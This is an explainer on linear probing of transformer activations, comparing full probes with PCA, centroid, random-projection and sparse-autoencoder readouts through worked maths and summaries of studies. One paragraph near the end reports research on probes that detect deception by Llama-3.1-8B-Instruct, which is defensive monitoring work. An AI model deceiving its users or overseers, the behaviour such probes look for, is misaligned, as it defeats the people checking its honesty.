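# Reading categories from transformer activations: linear probes compared with principal components, class centroids, random projections and sparse autoencoder latents

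## What is being read, and how a readout is scored

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output, and those numbers tend to differ between kinds of text. To study what the model represents, researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, on these numbers alone and check whether it can tell spam from ordinary messages, or true statements from false ones. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures one place in the network without changing the network.

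A probe's score depends on both the network and the features given to the classifier. These features can be all the activation values, a compressed version of them, or only the distances to a few class averages. A readout is a choice of features together with the classifier that uses them.

### One vector per text

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based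 Language Models*, write as two additions. For the token at position i and layer l:

x_mid = x(l−1) + Attention(all vectors up to position i)

x(l) = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and puts its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The paper also notes that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the whole space and every weight matrix to match. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself. A category is more likely to show up along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates.

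An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, or a pooled summary of several such vectors. Getting one activation per text therefore requires choosing a layer and either a token position or a pooling method.

The first is the layer, and middle layers are a common choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that ordinary probes did best at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and at layer 16, about halfway up, of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose in advance a layer at about 0.44 of the model's depth. They then tested ten depths in three models, and their chosen layer scored within 0.004 of the best one, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. In the Qwen2 and Llama code of a widely used software library, the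 vector returned for the last layer is slightly different in kind from the rest. It has already passed through a final normalisation, while the vectors for earlier layers are raw, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents.

The second decision is which tokens to read. A message of 40 tokens has 40 vectors at every layer. Many studies keep only the last one, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the entire text. Position can greatly affect accuracy. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear classifiers identified the task with 82–90% accuracy from the final token and 47–57% from the token 30th from the end, at the same layer.

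The alternative is pooling, which combines the vectors of many tokens into one. Mean pooling averages them, which dilutes anything that appears in only a few tokens. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each signal, which preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. For a linear classifier, averaging the vectors and then scoring the average gives the same number as scoring every token and then averaging the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes its mean-pooled probe the second way. The two orders can give different results if there is a nonlinear step between averaging and scoring.

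The best pooling rule varies by study and task. Sadeghi and Becker got better separation from the last token than from max pooling for both concepts they checked, in all three models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance content, the last token did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the other two.

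### Five readouts of a spam message

Suppose a collection of text messages in which someone has marked each one as spam (y = 1) or not spam (y = 0). That mark is the category label. A language model processes every message, and the researcher stores one activation per message, a vector of several thousand numbers. Five readouts could then sort a new message:

- A full probe learns one weight for every coordinate of the activation and adds up the weighted coordinates into a spam score.
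- A PCA-reduced probe (PCA is principal component analysis) first finds the k directions along which the training messages vary most, whatever their labels, and learns weights for those k values only.
- A centroid template averages the activations of the spam messages and those of the ordinary messages, and assigns the new message to the class whose average it resembles more.
- A random projection multiplies the activation by a matrix of random numbers to get k values, and a linear classifier learns to find spam from those.
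- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a linear classifier works from the latents, the numbers that give each direction's strength.

Kantamneni and colleagues included a spam task of this kind among their 113 datasets. One latent in their SAE was active on text-messaging vocabulary and separated spam from ordinary messages fairly well by itself.

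### Accuracy, AUC and chance

A classifier's score has to come from messages that played no part in training. When an activation has several thousand coordinates and there are only a few hundred training messages, a linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore split the data three ways. They fit the classifier on the training part, choose settings such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on a validation part, and compute the reported score on a held-out test part.

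Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. It means little without the class proportions. Guessing gets 0.5 when there are two balanced classes, but if 10% of the examples are spam, a classifier that never predicts "spam" gets 0.9.

AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 at any class ratio. If two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four spam-ordinary pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Unlike AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, accuracy also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy in this example is only 0.5, because the classifier misses one spam message and flags one ordinary one.

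On the spam task of Kantamneni and colleagues, the full probe on the last token reached an AUC of 0.999 and the best single latent reached 0.907. Sadeghi and Becker, who compare probes across models, subtract 0.5 from both scores and take the ratio. By that measure, the latent keeps about 82% of the full probe's above-chance performance. The latent also ranks roughly 93 of every 1,000 spam/non-spam pairs in the wrong order, compared with about one for the full probe. Both descriptions are correct, but the error count is often more informative when scores are near the top of the scale.

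Small gaps can also be noise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 0.9, its measured accuracy on 100 test examples typically differs from that by about 0.03.

### What "category signal" means

Category signal is the held-out performance of a stated readout, so it depends on both the activation and the readout. Alain and Bengio's work on image networks shows why the definition must include the readout. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot hold more information about the picture's class than the layer below did. Yet on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. The error fell because the class information became easier for a linear classifier to use, not because there was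 more of it. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which contains everything needed to identify the animal but is useless to a person looking at it.

The same inequality applies to the five readouts because each computes its features from the activation. Those features cannot contain more information about a new message's category than the activation does. A reduced readout can still outscore the full probe, because a classifier may learn more from limited training examples when the features are fewer or better arranged, and because an SAE's encoding is nonlinear and can expose a pattern that no single weighted sum of the original coordinates captures. A low score means that this classifier failed on these features after this training, but the category may still be present in a form that another readout would detect.

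A high score shows a signal for the label as the dataset assigns it, which may not match the property the label names. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that reached an AUC of 0.82 on a dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, though it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human-written ones in a space. This counts as a category signal by the definition above, but it probably has very little to do with authorship.

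### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two readouts are comparable when they are given the same layer, tokens, training examples, test split and tuning effort. If any of these differs, the gap between their scores reflects that difference as well as the choice of readout.

The result of comparing two probes can depend on which tokens each one uses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. The SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also pool over tokens, through learned attention weights, so more than half of the apparent wins came from the SAE probes having access to more tokens.

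*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the size of such effects by changing only the pooling rule while keeping the texts, layer and classifier fixed, across 17 concepts and three models. The best rule had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was wider on moderately difficult concepts, at 0.04 to 0.11, which is as large as many reported differences between readouts.

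Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Kantamneni and colleagues reasonably tried ten settings for each method and picked the best on validation data, but their comparison still has two small biases. They chose the SAEs and the number of latents partly from test scores, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data. They also picked layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which if anything favours those probes. The problem is worse across papers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and examined two that disagree about whether SAE features help classification. They concluded that nobody can attribute the disagreement to any one cause without first matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

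### A two-class example

With real activations nobody knows the true distribution of each class, so it is hard to say why one readout beats another. An artificial case makes the mechanisms visible, because every accuracy follows from a formula. It has 100 dimensions and two equally common classes. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread in both classes and no correlation between axes:

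| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axes 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the class means | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Variance within each class | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Axis 1 is like message length in the spam example, where spam might be somewhat longer on average but lengths vary greatly within both classes. Axis 2 varies less and indicates the category more reliably. The remaining 98 axes are unrelated to the category.

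A linear classifier picks a direction w, a list of 100 weights, and gives each activation x the score w·x, the sum of the weighted coordinates. It then compares the score with a threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Its accuracy is

accuracy(w) = Φ( ½ · |w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw) )

Here δ is the vector from one class mean to the other, (4, 3, 0, …, 0), so |w·δ| is the distance between the two average scores. Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, which in this example has 100, 1, 1, …, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

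Within each class, the scores follow a normal distribution, and the threshold lies |w·δ|/2 from the class's average score. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations, which Φ converts into the probability that a score falls on the correct side of the threshold. By symmetry, this probability is the same for both classes. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives the equivalent expression for the error rate. Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change the result, because the constant cancels.

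A classifier that uses axis 1 alone has a ratio of ½ · 4/10 = 0.2 and an accuracy of Φ(0.2) = 0.579. Using axis 2 alone gives a ratio of ½ · 3/1 = 1.5 and an accuracy of Φ(1.5) = 0.933. Any of the other 98 axes gives Φ(0) = 0.5, which is chance. Axis 1 is much less accurate than axis 2, even though its class means are farther apart, because the spread within each class is ten times as large along axis 1.

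AUC has a similar formula. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so if w points towards the positive class, the AUC is Φ( w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw) ). This gives 0.611 for axis 1 and 0.983 for axis 2. Moving the threshold on axis 2 from the midpoint to the mean score of the higher-scoring class would reduce accuracy from 0.933 to 0.749 without changing the AUC.

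The formula takes w as given and uses the true means and covariance, so a shortage of training examples doesn't lower any accuracy here. Any difference in accuracy between two linear readouts in this example comes from which directions are available to them or which are selected. The cues are aligned with the axes only for convenience. Rotating the whole example would spread both cues over all 100 coordinates, and a classifier with its weights rotated the same way would be exactly as accurate.

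## The full linear probe as the reference point

The full probe uses every coordinate of the activation. Other readouts are usually compared with it because a linear classifier on principal components, a random projection or the distances to two class averages is also a linear classifier on the original activation. The full probe could therefore, in principle, learn any classifier that those readouts could.

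### The logistic loss and its penalty

The usual full probe is a logistic regression. It gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is an offset, and it converts the score into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Take n training messages, with sᵢ = +1 for spam and sᵢ = −1 for an ordinary message. Training finds the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

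The first term, the logistic loss, is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows roughly in proportion to the score's magnitude when the sign is wrong. The second term, the L2 penalty, is λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a constant the researcher chooses.

Without the penalty there may be no solution. Suppose some w and b put every training message on the correct side. A message with a score of 1 on the correct side has a loss of 0.31. Doubling w and b cuts that to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten instead cuts it to 0.00005, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate the classical rule: unpenalised logistic regression has a finite solution only if the two classes overlap in the training set. The penalty increases with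 the size of the weights, so adding it to the loss gives a single finite solution.

The penalty also favours some directions over others. A direction along which activations vary little needs large weights to change the score, and large weights are penalised more. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, saw this effect when they used linear regression to read object positions from an untrained vision network, whose features have low variance. The regression explained 33% of the variance in the positions with a fixed penalty and 66% with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. A comparison that uses the same λ for every set of features can therefore put one set at a disadvantage solely because of its scale. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by searching penalty strengths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ on validation data.

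### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists had used linear decoders on brain recordings for years before anyone applied them systematically to artificial networks. Alain and Bengio did so in 2016. Their probe handles any number of classes by applying a softmax (the many-class version of the logistic function) to Wh + b, where h is the vector of features at one layer. They blocked the probe's gradients so that training the probe could not change the network.

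They kept the probe linear partly for practical reasons. The loss of a linear classifier is convex, so a bad score can't come from an unlucky start that leaves training stuck in a poor local minimum. A multi-layer probe loses that guarantee, and they thought it premature to use one. They also intended probes as a debugging tool. In one demonstration, they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

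### Why no linear reduction can beat it

Let W be a matrix with k rows and d columns that compresses the activation x to z = Wx. A linear classifier on z has k weights v, and its score is

v·z + b = vᵀWx + b = (Wᵀv)·x + b

This is a linear classifier on x with weights Wᵀv. For a PCA-reduced probe the rows of W are the leading principal components, and for a random projection they are random vectors. A centroid template that compares squared distances to two class averages μ₀ and μ₁ fits as well, because the ‖x‖² terms cancel:

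‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·x + constant

Every linear classifier available after a linear reduction is also available to the full probe. So with unlimited data, no linear reduction can beat the best full linear classifier, whichever measure defines "best". But a probe that minimises logistic loss may not have the highest possible accuracy, so a probe on the reduced activations can be slightly more accurate than the full probe even with unlimited data.

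A linear probe loses nothing from a reduction if the best w is a linear combination of the rows of W. This is always true when W is invertible, and Candès and Sur use the same fact to show that an invertible map never changes whether a hyperplane can separate two classes. An invertible W can still change what a penalised probe learns, because ‖v‖² and ‖Wᵀv‖² generally differ. Rescaling the coordinates changes the penalty, though rotating them does not.

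### The best direction in the two-class example

The accuracy formula for the two-class example depends on the ratio |w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw), where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within a class. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into the length of the vector Σ^(−1/2)δ multiplied by the cosine of its angle with u, ignoring sign. The ratio is largest when the two point the same way, which gives

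w = Σ⁻¹δ = (4/100, 3/1, 0, …, 0) = (0.04, 3, 0, …, 0)

The maximum is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = √(0.16 + 9) ≈ 3.027, and half of that gives an accuracy of Φ(1.513) ≈ 0.935. Axis 2 contributes 9 of the 9.16 under the square root, or 98%. Axis 2 alone gives an accuracy of 0.933, so the other axis adds only 0.002.

Because the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, logistic regression with no penalty and unlimited data would find exactly this direction. As the penalty λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches the difference of means, (4, 3, 0, …, 0). Accuracy along that direction is only 0.622 because the projection includes so much of the noise on axis 1.

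### Where the ordering breaks down

The nesting argument compares the best possible classifiers, but a real probe must estimate its weights from limited data. In the two-class example, suppose the full probe learns the right weights on axes 1 and 2 but also puts a small stray weight on each of the 98 irrelevant axes. Stray weights of about 0.04, just over 1% of the weight on axis 2, add enough noise to cancel the full probe's advantage over axis 2 alone. If the researcher knew the covariance and had to estimate only the class averages, the stray weights would typically be about 2/√n for n messages. The full probe would then need about 2,400 messages to match a one-dimensional classifier that had been given the right axis. A reduction can outperform the full probe in this way only if it keeps a good direction.

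The argument also doesn't cover nonlinear features. A latent in a typical sparse autoencoder stays at zero until a weighted sum of the coordinates passes a threshold. Suppose half the spam messages have the value −2 on some coordinate, half have +2, and all ordinary messages have 0. A linear score on that coordinate ranks one group of spam above the ordinary messages and the other below, for an AUC of 0.5. The sum of two latents, one active above 1 and the other below −1, separates the classes perfectly.

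*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. The activations contained the information, but a linear probe could read it accurately only when the discs were labelled by player instead of by colour.

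Nonlinear classifiers don't often do much better than linear probes, at least on training sets of modest size. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on raw activations with at most 1,024 training examples, and found that logistic regression had the best test AUC more often than any of four alternatives, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

### Why perfect training accuracy is weak evidence

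The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates, so a full probe on it has 3,585 adjustable numbers including the offset. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. With N points and m adjustable weights, there are 2^N possible labellings in two classes, and the number that a hyperplane can separate is

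C(N, m) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to m − 1

The four corners of a square are a simple test of the formula. A line in the plane has m = 3 weights, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings as separable by a line. In the other two, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one new point to N existing ones. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in one way, or in two if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one weight, so C(N, m − 1) of the labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(N + 1, m) = C(N, m) + C(N, m − 1), and repeating the step gives the formula. The only condition is that the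 points have no special alignment, which duplicate messages with different labels, for instance, would violate.

For Gemma-2-9B, a hyperplane can separate every possible labelling of up to 3,585 training messages, including a random one. At 7,170 messages, it can separate exactly half of the possible labellings. The share drops quickly around that point, from about 98% at 7,000 messages to 2% at 7,340 by Orhan's approximation. The training sets of Kantamneni and colleagues have at most 1,024 examples, far below 3,585, so a linear probe can reach perfect training accuracy on them with any labels.

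Candès and Sur extended the result to other kinds of labels, assuming Gaussian features. The limit is higher when classes are unbalanced. If labels are random but 90% fall in one class, separation remains likely up to about 3.9 examples per coordinate, or roughly 14,000 examples for this model. Labels that depend on the features are even easier to separate.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set put it in different classes. With 1,024 messages in 3,584 dimensions, every new message is ambiguous unless it has a special alignment with the training set. The training labels alone don't determine its class, which depends on which separating hyperplane the penalty selects. Probes still often generalise well because real categories tend to cluster, which Cover explicitly left out of his analysis. Testing a probe on held-out messages shows whether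 it has generalised. When Alain and Bengio introduced probes, they warned that a probe's measurements are meaningless if it has enough features to fit random labels.

### Any correlated cue will do

A held-out score can reveal that a probe has memorised its training labels, but not that it relies on a misleading cue. The training loss depends only on how well the probe's output predicts the label, so training puts weight on any direction that helps, whatever it represents. If a cue correlates with the label in both the training and test sets, using it raises the held-out score too.

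On the dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, one SAE latent scored well by tracking final punctuation. The full probe reads the last token, so it could use the same cue. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the full probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The full probe had the same flaw as the latent, but finding it took this extra step.

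The two-class example shows how much accuracy this can lose. Suppose axis 2 stands for final punctuation and axis 1 for a genuine but weak mark of authorship. The best direction is still (0.04, 3, 0, …, 0), with an accuracy of 0.935 on test texts from the same source. On new texts where punctuation no longer differs between the classes, the same weights give an accuracy of 0.511, even with the threshold reset to the new midpoint. A classifier using only the authorship cue would reach 0.579.

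### Does the architecture make categories linearly readable?

Linear probes work on transformers for a wide range of categories, which is surprising for such nonlinear systems. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture requires features to be linearly readable. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream by matrix multiplication. Each attention head copies information from one token position to another through a fixed matrix, called its OV circuit, and the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. They argue that any feature read through these matrices must occupy the same subspace in every context.

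Their theorem applies to "communicable" features, which occur in more than one context and can be recovered in all of them by the same weighted sum of the linear interface's outputs. If the interface is a matrix M and the weights are φ, then φᵀMx = (Mᵀφ)·x, so the direction Mᵀφ recovers the feature from the activation x. This repeats the nesting argument, and it is useful because it shows that if a later component reads a category linearly, a linear probe at the same point can read it too. But the definition already assumes linear readability, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that "spam" or "true" is communicable. It also doesn't cover the nonlinear routes through a transformer, such as the one Saurez and colleagues mention, the computation by which attention sets how much each position draws on the others.

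Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. (Guessing would get about 1%.) In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a model can solve a task without making the answer fully linearly readable when no later layer requires a linear form. However, the experiment tested the answer the model was trained to give, and a language model has no comparable requirement to produce a researcher's category label.

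Their classification tests on four language models don't settle the question either. They classified from the outputs of single attention heads, not the residual stream, and reported the best head for each method, which inflates the results. They also left out supervised probes, arguing that these tend to overfit, so there is no full probe to compare with.

Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier theoretical results they review apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. The attention-head argument does apply to the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why linear readouts would work better there than in the last layer. The survey also lists concepts that models store in curved shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A linear probe can still pick out Monday, because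 a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the others, but no line in the plane of that circle can separate alternate days from the rest.

A linear probe can succeed on a nonlinear network, even an untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe can read any reasonably smooth property of the input from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. They conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. A probe can also fail on a linear representation if the model packs in more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap.

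Kutluozen and colleagues also define a stricter standard, the "linear world model", in which the probed properties account for most of the variance in the features. A model can score well on a probe without meeting this standard. In DINOv3, a trained vision model, linear readouts explained 88% of the variance in the positions of objects in a picture, but those positions linearly explained only 18% of the variance in the model's features.

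## Principal components: when high variance and category information part ways

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions by their variance, without using the category labels. The leading components therefore retain category information only if the categories differ along high-variance directions, which PCA does not guarantee.

### From activations to k components

PCA starts from n training activations x₁, …, xₙ and takes four steps:

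1. Subtract the average activation μ from each one, which centres the data on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions u for which Cu = λu. They are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along u.
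4. Sort the eigenvectors from the largest λ to the smallest, keep the first k as the rows of a matrix W, and replace each activation x with the k numbers z = W(x − μ).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the perpendicular directions of principal components as a weakness, because the features inside a model can correlate and overlap. This is a problem when interpreting a single component, but it doesn't limit a probe trained on all k components, because the probe can combine them into any direction in the subspace they span.

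As with any linear reduction, a probe with weights v on the k components is equivalent to a full probe with weights Wᵀv. Centring changes only the offset, as Yao, Anand and colleagues show in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026). The vector Wᵀv combines the k kept directions, so it gives zero weight to every direction perpendicular to them. A penalty only reduces a full probe's use of low-variance directions, whereas PCA prevents the probe from using any direction it drops.

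Yao and colleagues needed this mapping because they compared probes from two datasets, and each dataset had its own components. The cosine similarity between matching components (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged close to zero. The direction labeled "component 3" therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

Researchers most often use principal components to compress each activation vector to k numbers, then train a probe on those numbers with labels. Sometimes they use the first component alone as a detector, without training a classifier. They also plot the first two components and look for clusters. If a category is separated only along component 10, a probe on the first 16 components can find it, but the detector and the plot will both miss it.

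### A small component that holds the category

In the two-class example, the covariance across all messages is larger than the covariance Σ within a class, because the gap between the class means adds variance of its own. With equally common classes, C = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the means. Its eigenvectors give these results:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Components 3 to 100 |
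|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 104.1 | 3.2 | 1 each |
| Share of all variance | 50.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% each |
| Accuracy of this component alone | 0.581 | 0.916 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy of a probe on all components so far | 0.581 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

Component 1 is less than two degrees from axis 1, the noisy "message length" axis, and component 2 is almost the same as axis 2, the reliable cue. Together they span the same plane as the two axes, so a probe on both components matches the best full probe.

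The variance along any direction is the variance within the classes plus a quarter of the squared gap between the class means. PCA ranks directions by this sum, but accuracy depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread within the classes. Component 1 ranks first because its within-class spread is very large. The class gap accounts for only about 4% of its variance, compared with about 66% for component 2.

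Component 2's rank also depends on the low variance of the other 98 axes. If each of those had a variance of 4 instead of 1, they would still be irrelevant to the category, and the best probe on all 100 components would still have an accuracy of 0.935. But the useful component would drop from second place to last. The first 99 components would hold 99.4% of the variance, yet a probe on them would have an accuracy of 0.581. Adding the last component, which holds the other 0.6%, would raise the accuracy to 0.935.

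The order of the components also depends on the units of the coordinates. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA, so that no coordinate dominates because of its scale. In the original example, the first component then has only 1.2% of the variance and gives an accuracy of 0.819. The other useful direction becomes the last component, so the probe doesn't reach 0.935 until k = 100.

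### Why a sweep over k tells more than variance retained

To find where category information falls in the variance ordering, we can train a probe on the first k components for several values of k and compare the held-out scores. If the score jumps between k = 8 and k = 16, components 9 to 16 carry category information that the first eight lack. The jump comes at k = 2 in the two-class example and at k = 100 in the version with noisier axes.

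The percentage of variance retained doesn't measure how much category information the first k components keep, because it is computed without the labels. If a researcher labels the same messages first by spam and then by language, the percentage at each k stays the same, but the two accuracy curves may be very different.

A rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" can therefore keep too many components or too few. In the original example, two components hold only 52.3% of the variance but lose no accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component holds more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The same rule would keep only that component.

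When training data is limited, a probe's test accuracy can fall as the number of principal components, k, grows, because each added component gives the probe more noise to fit. If accuracy levels off, the probe gained nothing from the extra components with that amount of data, but they may still contain information about the category.

### The word-embedding precedent

Researchers knew about this mismatch before they probed large language models. In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019), Raunak, Gupta and colleagues studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. For each of three sets of 300-dimensional embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText), they split the principal components into the top, middle and bottom 100. They then averaged the word vectors in each sentence and trained logistic regression on nine sentence-classification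 tasks.

The top 100 components held 53% of the variance in GloVe and 75% in fastText, while the bottom 100 held about 10% in both. Accuracy differed much less. On film reviews, it was 70.7% with GloVe's top 100 components, 73.0% with the middle 100 and 67.6% with the bottom 100, compared with 75.7% with all 300.

Raunak and colleagues concluded that variance is a poor guide to usefulness, but their classification results support a milder version of that claim. High-variance components were usually better, but by far less than their share of the variance would suggest. The middle components beat the top ones in 6 of 27 comparisons, all with GloVe, and the bottom components beat the top ones in only 2.

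The evidence is stronger for syntax. When a classifier had to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, FastText's bottom 100 components gave 56.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for the top 100. Raunak and colleagues tested GloVe's components one at a time on two syntactic tasks. Accuracy showed no trend with rank, and the best component for each task was among the bottom 100.

### Sweeps and truncations in 2026

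The most direct test on a current model is a sweep by Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. He put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 2,048-dimensional activations. The model answered some correctly, refused some and confabulated on the rest, confidently giving a wrong answer. He trained probes to predict labels such as "refusal" or "correct" from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its reply. For each probe, he standardised the coordinates, reduced them to 16 components and fitted a logistic regression.

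He then repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components. For each label, the accuracy at the best layer varied by at most 5 percentage points. So the first four components, 0.2% of the dimensions, already contained most of the information these probes could read.

Five points is not always a small difference, though. Kazei's probe for correct answers beat the best classifier that used only the question text and its metadata by 2.4 points, less than the width of the band. The sweep also reports the best of 29 layers at each k, so a gain at one layer can hide a loss at another. It stops at 64 components and has no full probe for comparison, so it can't show whether the remaining directions hold more category information.

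In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's written chain of thought, made the model continue from there, and recorded whether the error carried through to a wrong answer. For each continuation by Gemma-2-9B-IT, they joined the activations from three token positions into one vector of 10,752 numbers, then reduced it to 128 principal components. At layer 22 these held 52.7% of the variance. The study did not vary the number of components, so it is not good evidence that such compression is harmless.

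Probes on the 128 components worked fairly well, so these components held useful information about the model's behaviour. A linear probe was 79.4% accurate at identifying continuations that silently ignored the error, 12.2 points better than always guessing the more common class. A small neural network was 86.2% accurate at detecting errors that carried through. Jia and Mu report no probe on the full vector, so we can't tell whether the other 47.3% of the variance held additional information.

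The first 128 principal components capture 52.7% of the variance, which suggests that the variance is spread over many directions. Jia and Mu attribute the low percentage to redundancy between the three token positions, but redundancy alone would raise it, because coordinates that repeat each other concentrate the variance in fewer components.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested the ordering of components by variance. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and applied them to three other datasets. They then searched the first 100 components of the role-playing data for the ones that best helped the probe transfer, and selected between 8 and 15 on average. For comparison, they used the same number of highest-variance components.

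The top components did as well as the selected ones on the easiest dataset but much worse on the other two, where the selected components reached AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832, compared with 0.706 and 0.606 for the full probe. The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so its scores are an upper limit on what this kind of selection could achieve. They still show that useful components were scattered through the first 100 rather than concentrated at the top.

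The later studies support the main lesson of the 2019 result, that variance doesn't measure usefulness. They haven't tested its more surprising finding, that the lowest-variance components can be the best ones, because none of them trained a probe on those components alone. Kazei's sweep even suggests that the information about some categories lies among the highest-variance components.

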